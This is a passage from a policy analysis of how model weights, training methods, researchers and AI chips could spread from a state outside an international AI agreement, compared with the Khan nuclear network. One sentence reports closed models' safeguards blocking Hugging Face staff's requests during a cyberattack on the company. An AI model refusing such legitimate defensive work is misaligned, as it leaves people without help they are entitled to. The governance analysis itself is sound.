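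A private transfer would leave little trace. The file could travel over an encrypted connection or on a disk in someone's luggage. An intelligence agency might notice the buyer acquiring chips or using more electricity, but probably only if the buyer ran the model on a large scale. Otherwise the agency's best chance of discovering the transfer would be an informant or an intercepted message, which is how agencies learned much of what they knew about Khan.

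The buyer of a centrifuge plant needs spare parts, which gives the seller some lasting influence, but a state that buys model weights needs nothing more from the seller. It can also copy the weights for a third state, as Khan's associates copied centrifuge drawings onto CDs. A holdout that wanted to keep control would do better to run the model itself and sell access, because it could then see how the customer used the model and cut off service after a quarrel. This would be a weaker form of onward transfer that the holdout could largely reverse.

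### Theft

The most likely thieves of a holdout's weights are other states or well-organised criminals. The holdout gains nothing from such a theft, but it may still neglect security because protecting weights costs money and slows researchers down. The agreement could also cut its developers off from security specialists in member countries.

Theft of model weights can be hard to notice because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Dutch intelligence was already watching Khan when he left the Netherlands with the Urenco blueprints. Large files take longer to copy, which gives defenders more time to spot the transfer, and some developers limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold their weights. At 10 megabits a second, Large 4 would take almost ten days to copy, though its smallest compressed version would take about two. Once a copy is outside, the developer cannot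 get it back or be sure how many others exist.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes among its open questions how developers could strongly secure model weights and what governments could do to promote this. It also describes a possible world in which rival states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. That arrangement needs security strong enough to keep weights away from terrorists but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress. An agreement's members would face the same conflict over a holdout's security, since stronger security would stop thieves but also keep out the members' own spies.

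A government could also give model weights away and claim they were stolen. Outsiders still cannot establish how much Khan's superiors knew about his sales. A holdout's claim of a break-in would be at least as hard to disprove, since there would be no physical equipment to count, like Pakistan's retired centrifuges.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a model large numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The copy is partial because it learns mainly what the questions cover. The imitator still needs chips and skilled staff, so distillation mainly helps developers that can already train models. A holdout would seldom intend to help them, but would accept the risk to earn money by selling access to its model.

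The company that runs the original model has records of the questions, and unusual numbers or patterns of them may reveal an imitator. Linking the accounts to a particular developer is harder. Similar answers are weak evidence of copying, since most developers train on much of the same text from the internet. The company can close the accounts, but it cannot remove what the other model has already learned.

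Most public accusations of distillation concern Chinese developers copying American models. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and narrowed the gap with closed models, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling models improperly. @IT reports that the White House suggested it might impose sanctions or forbid American companies to use Chinese models. Developers who object to distillation generally say it breaks their terms of service. They avoid claiming copyright infringement because lawyers disagree on whether copyright covers a model's weights.

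In October Anthropic, an American developer, described how it had strengthened its defences against distillation. Developers also increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to imitators. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation. Outsiders cannot easily check either side's claims, because American companies hold the usage records and Chinese companies know what data they trained on.

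The forecasts give a rough idea of how much time distillation may save Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and suggests that the gap with Chinese models could now grow to nine months. If defences against distillation caused all of that growth, distillation would have been saving Chinese developers about three to six months. But stricter rules on renting chips explain part of the forecast, so the real saving is probably smaller.

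If members of an AI agreement stopped building stronger models, a holdout that had relied on copying theirs would have nothing better to copy, and its progress might slow. If the holdout moved ahead anyway, developers elsewhere could distil its models. The draft agreement's cap on further training would restrict this in member states, but developers using small clusters could evade the cap.

### American rules on published weights

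The United States has considered controls on model weights several times but has not restricted published weights. NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restrictions, though it did not rule out later ones. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including how quickly the abilities of closed models appeared in open models.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule exempted all published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to smuggle a model worse than one they could download. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have loosened the controls on closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and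 told officials not to enforce it.

The White House's threats of July 2026 concerned American companies using foreign weights, not developers publishing their own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, soon responded by publishing a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined a day later. No general ban on Chinese models is known to have followed. A law against publishing weights might fail in court, because American judges have treated computer code as speech protected by the Constitution.

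In the European Union, developers of freely licensed models have lighter duties unless the authorities consider a model a systemic risk. The law presumes this risk for models trained with very large amounts of computing. News.at could not determine from Mistral's documents how the company had classified Large 4. An agreement restricting publication would therefore need new law in both places, and it would not bind a holdout.

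### How long old weights stay useful

Published weights lose much of their commercial value as better models appear. Better models also help defenders. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, the owners of important systems have that long to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable one. A leak of year-old weights from a holdout might then do little damage.

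The weakness of this argument is that a model doesn't become less capable when a better one appears. RedMonk argues that ordinary users care mainly whether a model is good enough for their work, and it judged that open-weight models had reached that level by April 2026, or by July at the latest. People who want to misuse a model may also need only one that is good enough. Iran, which had no centrifuges, was glad to buy the P-1 from Khan even though Pakistan had already retired it.

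The argument also depends on the best models continuing to improve. An effective agreement would stop most of that improvement, so a model that a holdout published could remain among the strongest in the world for years. Defenders in member states might have nothing better to use against it. Members would then have more reason to worry about published weights than governments do today, unless they kept stronger models for defence and limited who could use them.

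Open models also have benefits. NTIA argues that they let smaller organisations take part in AI research, reduce the power of a few large companies and let people use AI without sending private data to a developer. They can also help defenders. When Hugging Face came under cyberattack this year, its staff first tried closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. They used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.

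People disagree most about the worst misuse. Barnett and Scher expect developers to publish highly capable models if governments regulate AI only lightly, and they think such models would greatly increase the danger from biological weapons, which are difficult to defend against. Others reply that making biological or nuclear weapons is far harder in practice than attacking software. Libya's experience as Khan's customer gives that reply some support, since it had detailed bomb papers and still could not have made the components. Its experience is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because someone with the weights may need little more than a computer.

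An agreement could preserve many of the benefits by allowing companies to publish models below a certain level, but the result would depend heavily on the level chosen. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it published in January 2026. That is nearly six times the limit that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes for new models. Under that limit, companies could no longer train models of that size, but anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.5 would still have it.

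## How know-how, people and chips would spread from an AI holdout

Even if an AI holdout kept its model weights secret, its training methods, the people who know how to use them, and its chips could still spread. Anyone can read about methods published in a research paper, but chips have to be shipped across borders, as centrifuge parts were.

### Better methods under a cap on computing

Better training methods, such as new model designs, better data and more efficient use of chips, weaken a cap on computing because they reduce how much computing a dangerous model needs. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if methods improve threefold each year, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

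The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans new training above 10^24 FLOP and leaves runs of up to 10^22 FLOP unsupervised. If the computing needed to train a model fell a hundredfold, a model at the ban's threshold could be trained without supervision. That drop would take about 4.2 years if the requirement fell threefold each year, or about 2.6 years if it fell sixfold. Training the model on 16 H100s, the most the draft allows outside monitored sites, would then take about a week instead of two years.

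Some stronger models could be matched by training runs below the ban's compute threshold much sooner. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a model as capable would fall below the threshold after about 1.6 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so models as capable as those would need more than eight years to reach the unsupervised range at the slower rate of 3 times a year.

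The figure of 3 is rounded from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored by how well each predicted the next word in standard texts, and fitted a formula relating the score to the model's size, training data and date. They estimated that the computing needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months. Their estimate covers only the main stage of training, not later refinements, which can also make a model much more capable.

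The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers. It used 38 tests to put 179 models on one scale of ability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, the study looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained by the same recipe. Estimates from the three families ranged from no improvement to 50 times a year. The study also measured progress among the most efficient models of each period, instead of the most capable, and got 9 times a year.

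*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a rate of 3.2 times a year, based on the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a science test and adjusted for better hardware.

| Estimate | Fall in computing needed per year | Time for a hundredfold fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, next-word prediction | 2.7 times | 4.6 years | 2.5 to 7.9 years |
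| 2025 study, most capable models | 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.2 years to never |
| 2025 study, most efficient models | 9 times | 2.1 years | 1.2 to 4.2 years |
| Price of running open-weight models | 3.2 times | 3.9 years | 2.4 to 10.7 years |

Scher and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* both take the figure of 3 from the 2024 study, so their agreement does not confirm the figure.

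### Whether the gains would reach small clusters

All these calculations assume that methods help small training runs as much as large ones, which they may not. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that they had no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by using every modern method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports tests on training runs of about 10^15 FLOP, in which all the innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 8. Most of the progress it measured at larger scales came from replacing an older design with the transformer. But the draft's unsupervised limit is ten million times larger than those test runs, so they provide little evidence about what a cluster of 16 chips could do.

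*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise concludes that progress in methods has mostly favoured large training runs. The benefit of new methods might therefore run out if computing stopped growing. The paper also suggests that a lasting shortage of computing could push researchers towards methods for small runs, as it already does to some extent in universities.

This means a weak holdout of the kind Finke has in mind could help a cheat inside the agreement more than a rich one would. Being short of chips, it would have a strong reason to improve small runs, and a hidden cluster would need those methods. A rich holdout would mostly develop methods for huge data centres, which the cheat could not make much use of.

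The historical rates also reflect research done worldwide. If members stopped their research and the rest of the world continued at a quarter of the old pace, a hundredfold gain would take about 17 years at the slower rate instead of four. Automated research could shorten the time again.

### Papers and trade secrets

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid members to publish, teach, fund or host research that brings superintelligence closer. A holdout's researchers could still post such work online, where people in member states could read it. The draft allows only listed methods in monitored runs, so new methods would be most useful in smaller runs.

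Members could respond by lowering the limits. The draft lets the head of its technical body do so at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. After each reduction, inspectors would also have to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), this process would end once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, because controls on computing would then probably be unworkable.

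Developers keep much of what they know out of their papers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that methods shared across the industry made training about 7.5 times more efficient over the period it covers. Private methods made a much larger difference, and one developer could need up to 61 times as much computing as another to reach the same ability. If efficiency triples each year, a 61-fold gap equals about 3.7 years of progress. A lagging developer that bought everything the best one knew should expect to save less than that, because models from a single developer also vary considerably, partly by luck. Even so, a holdout that published nothing could still sell valuable know-how in private.

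### People who carry the skill

A case at Google resembles Khan's theft of the Urenco designs in some ways. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while setting up his own AI company in China. Unlike Khan, who was in Pakistan when the Dutch tried him, Ding was still in California when police arrested him, so US courts could punish him.

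Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met the security level at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Some companies have since tightened their security.

A rival can usually get a lab's know-how by hiring its researchers, without stealing any files. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory, with some pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. Companies can sue over stolen documents, but former employees will still remember which experiments failed.

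It is unclear how much of this skill a person has to learn by doing. Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into stages, in which a new user gets access to it, puts it to use, and fits it into existing systems. He thinks digital technologies are much harder to keep from new users, but that users without trained staff or a competent organisation struggle with the later stages as they do with other technologies. He was writing about AI as a tool for nuclear programmes, so his argument applies to AI development only by analogy.

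Some evidence suggests that AI skill is scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to the best models is probably in the hundreds. They also quote the head of an Amazon laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. Large training runs fail in ways that manuals do not cover, and experienced engineers notice the trouble sooner.

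However, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. They had learned on the job at home, with help from published research. A country with good universities and plenty of chips can therefore train its own experts, while a customer more like Libya would probably need to import some.

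Researchers with good jobs in their chosen field do not move between countries as readily as these worries suggest. Carnegie Endowment researchers found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI scientists who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions. But an agreement that closed the leading laboratories would put thousands of specialists out of work at once, and a holdout would be the only place where they could continue their work.

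The draft addresses this. It cites a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and it proposes interviewing former AI researchers, tracking their jobs and paying some of them well to stay away from banned research. These measures would be intrusive, and a democracy might not keep them up for decades.

AI may also reduce the need for experienced people. Iranian engineers had to meet Khan's middlemen when their centrifuges failed, but a developer with a capable model can ask it what has gone wrong with a training run. As models get better at research, a customer who has the holdout's files would have less need of its engineers.

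### Chips, front companies and transit states

Chips are the closest match to Khan's trade because they are valuable physical goods that smugglers move through front companies and third countries. But chips are easier to control at the source than nuclear-related goods. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods with civil and military uses, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain.

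Smugglers have nevertheless moved large quantities past American export controls. Most of the figures below come from the authorities, and the people charged may not be convicted.

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Its home affairs minister put their value at about $390 million.
- In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They alleged that 400 A100s, an older model than the H100, had got through and that officers had stopped two later shipments.
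- In December 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas businessman and his company. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and the newer H200s. Officers seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.
- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

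At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s, which could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. Chips work when they arrive, unlike Libya's centrifuge parts, but the buyer still needs power, cooling and people who can link thousands of them.

The December case also shows how a government's other aims affect enforcement. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Unlicensed exports remained a crime, but prosecutors were pursuing people for shipping a chip that the president was willing to license. In the 1980s, Washington similarly arrested people smuggling goods to Pakistan but waived the penalty on Pakistan itself.

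A holdout could be the destination, a transit point or the original seller of smuggled chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them. AI chips are typically used for only a few years, so a holdout without its own factories would have less and less to pass on. One with factories would be like Pakistan after it built Kahuta, able to supply others whatever the members did.

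Old equipment needs watching too, as Pakistan's retired centrifuges showed. The draft closes this gap for members by treating broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, but that rule would not apply to a holdout's old chips.

The comparison with centrifuges is less exact because chips can be rented. A customer can run a training job over the internet on chips in another country, so a holdout could supply computing without shipping anything. The draft makes a member state responsible for people on its territory who rent chips this way, but the records would be in the holdout's data centre.

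### A secret project inside a member state

Khan's customers cheated on the NPT while they were members of it. A government could likewise sign an AI agreement and use a holdout to supply a hidden project. It could download the holdout's methods, hire its engineers as consultants and buy chips that the agreement's members had never recorded.

Those records are the draft's main defence. Each member must list its large clusters within 120 days, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips made in the holdout would go untracked unless customs officers or an informant noticed them.

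A hidden cluster need not be large. Scher and colleagues think a site with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Under their assumptions about training speed, 100 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under four months. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about two weeks. A cheat would therefore gain more from having both the holdout's research and its chips than from having either alone.

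If members suspected a site, they could request a challenge inspection, which gives the host 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But the council that approves inspections acts by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself.

Inspectors would also find less evidence at an AI site than at a nuclear one. Once operators have wiped the disks, a training run leaves no trace comparable to the uranium particles at Natanz. Inspectors could still find unregistered chips, but a cluster of 100 would fill only about 13 standard servers.

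An insider may therefore be the most likely source of exposure. The draft offers informants and their families asylum and cancels confidentiality contracts that would silence them.

### What an outside observer would see first

If a holdout published its methods, the papers or code would be the first sign. Experts could try the methods within days, though they might take much longer to learn whether they worked in large training runs. Outsiders would probably notice a private sale only when the customer released a model too good for the chips it was known to have. If the customer never released the model, there might be no sign of the sale.

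The first sign among specialists would be a change in their ordinary behaviour. Several might resign within a few months, move to the same city or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Silence from AI researchers would be weaker evidence, because companies already keep much of their work secret.

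Chip deals would usually show up first in trade records. A newly founded company might order far more servers than it had room for, or a country with few data centres might import enough servers for several. If nobody noticed the order, a large site would later be detectable from its construction and power use, but a small one might not be.

Published weights would be visible at once, while a private transfer might leave no sign unless the buyer began acquiring many chips.

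### Which nuclear controls would carry over

Washington told Zia that Pakistan must not pass the technology on, but this condition failed partly because nobody could check it. An AI agreement could enforce such a condition more easily on chips than on anything else. Members might supply chips to a holdout on condition that it sold none of them and let inspectors count them. The holdout would need replacements every few years, so members could stop supplying it if any chips went missing.

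Belfield proposes an agreement under which only states with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would normally refuse a holdout any chips. This would slow the holdout's own work, but members would have no supply to withhold if it sold to others. Supplying the holdout would strengthen a programme that members wanted to stop, much as American aid helped Pakistan's government while it was building a bomb.

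| Nuclear control | Weights | Know-how | People | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Weak: a holdout issues its own licences, and a file needs no freight company | Weak: a paper is public once it is online | Partial: members can license work abroad by their own experts, but not by the holdout's | Strong: few companies make the chips, and most are in likely member states |
| Interdiction | Almost none: there is no cargo to stop | None, for the same reason | Weak: border officers would have to know whom to stop, and most travel is innocent | Good: officers can seize crates, as they did in the Texas case, but renting avoids them |
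| Criminal law | Good against thieves within reach; useless against a lawful publisher abroad | Partial: members can punish their own citizens for using banned methods, if they find out | Partial: it reaches people who take files, like Ding, but not what they remember | Good against brokers in member states, though cases come after some chips have gone |
| No-transfer condition | Partial: publication would break it openly, but a private sale would be hard to prove | Weak: governments would argue over what counts as a banned method | Weak: a holdout could keep its experts at home, but outsiders could hardly check their advice | Best: inspectors can count chips, and members can stop replacements |
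| Recruiting insiders | Best chance of detecting a secret sale, since few other signs exist | Good: several people must know about a private deal | Good: the critical group is small and its members know one another | Good: the trade needs brokers, shippers and technicians, any of whom may talk |
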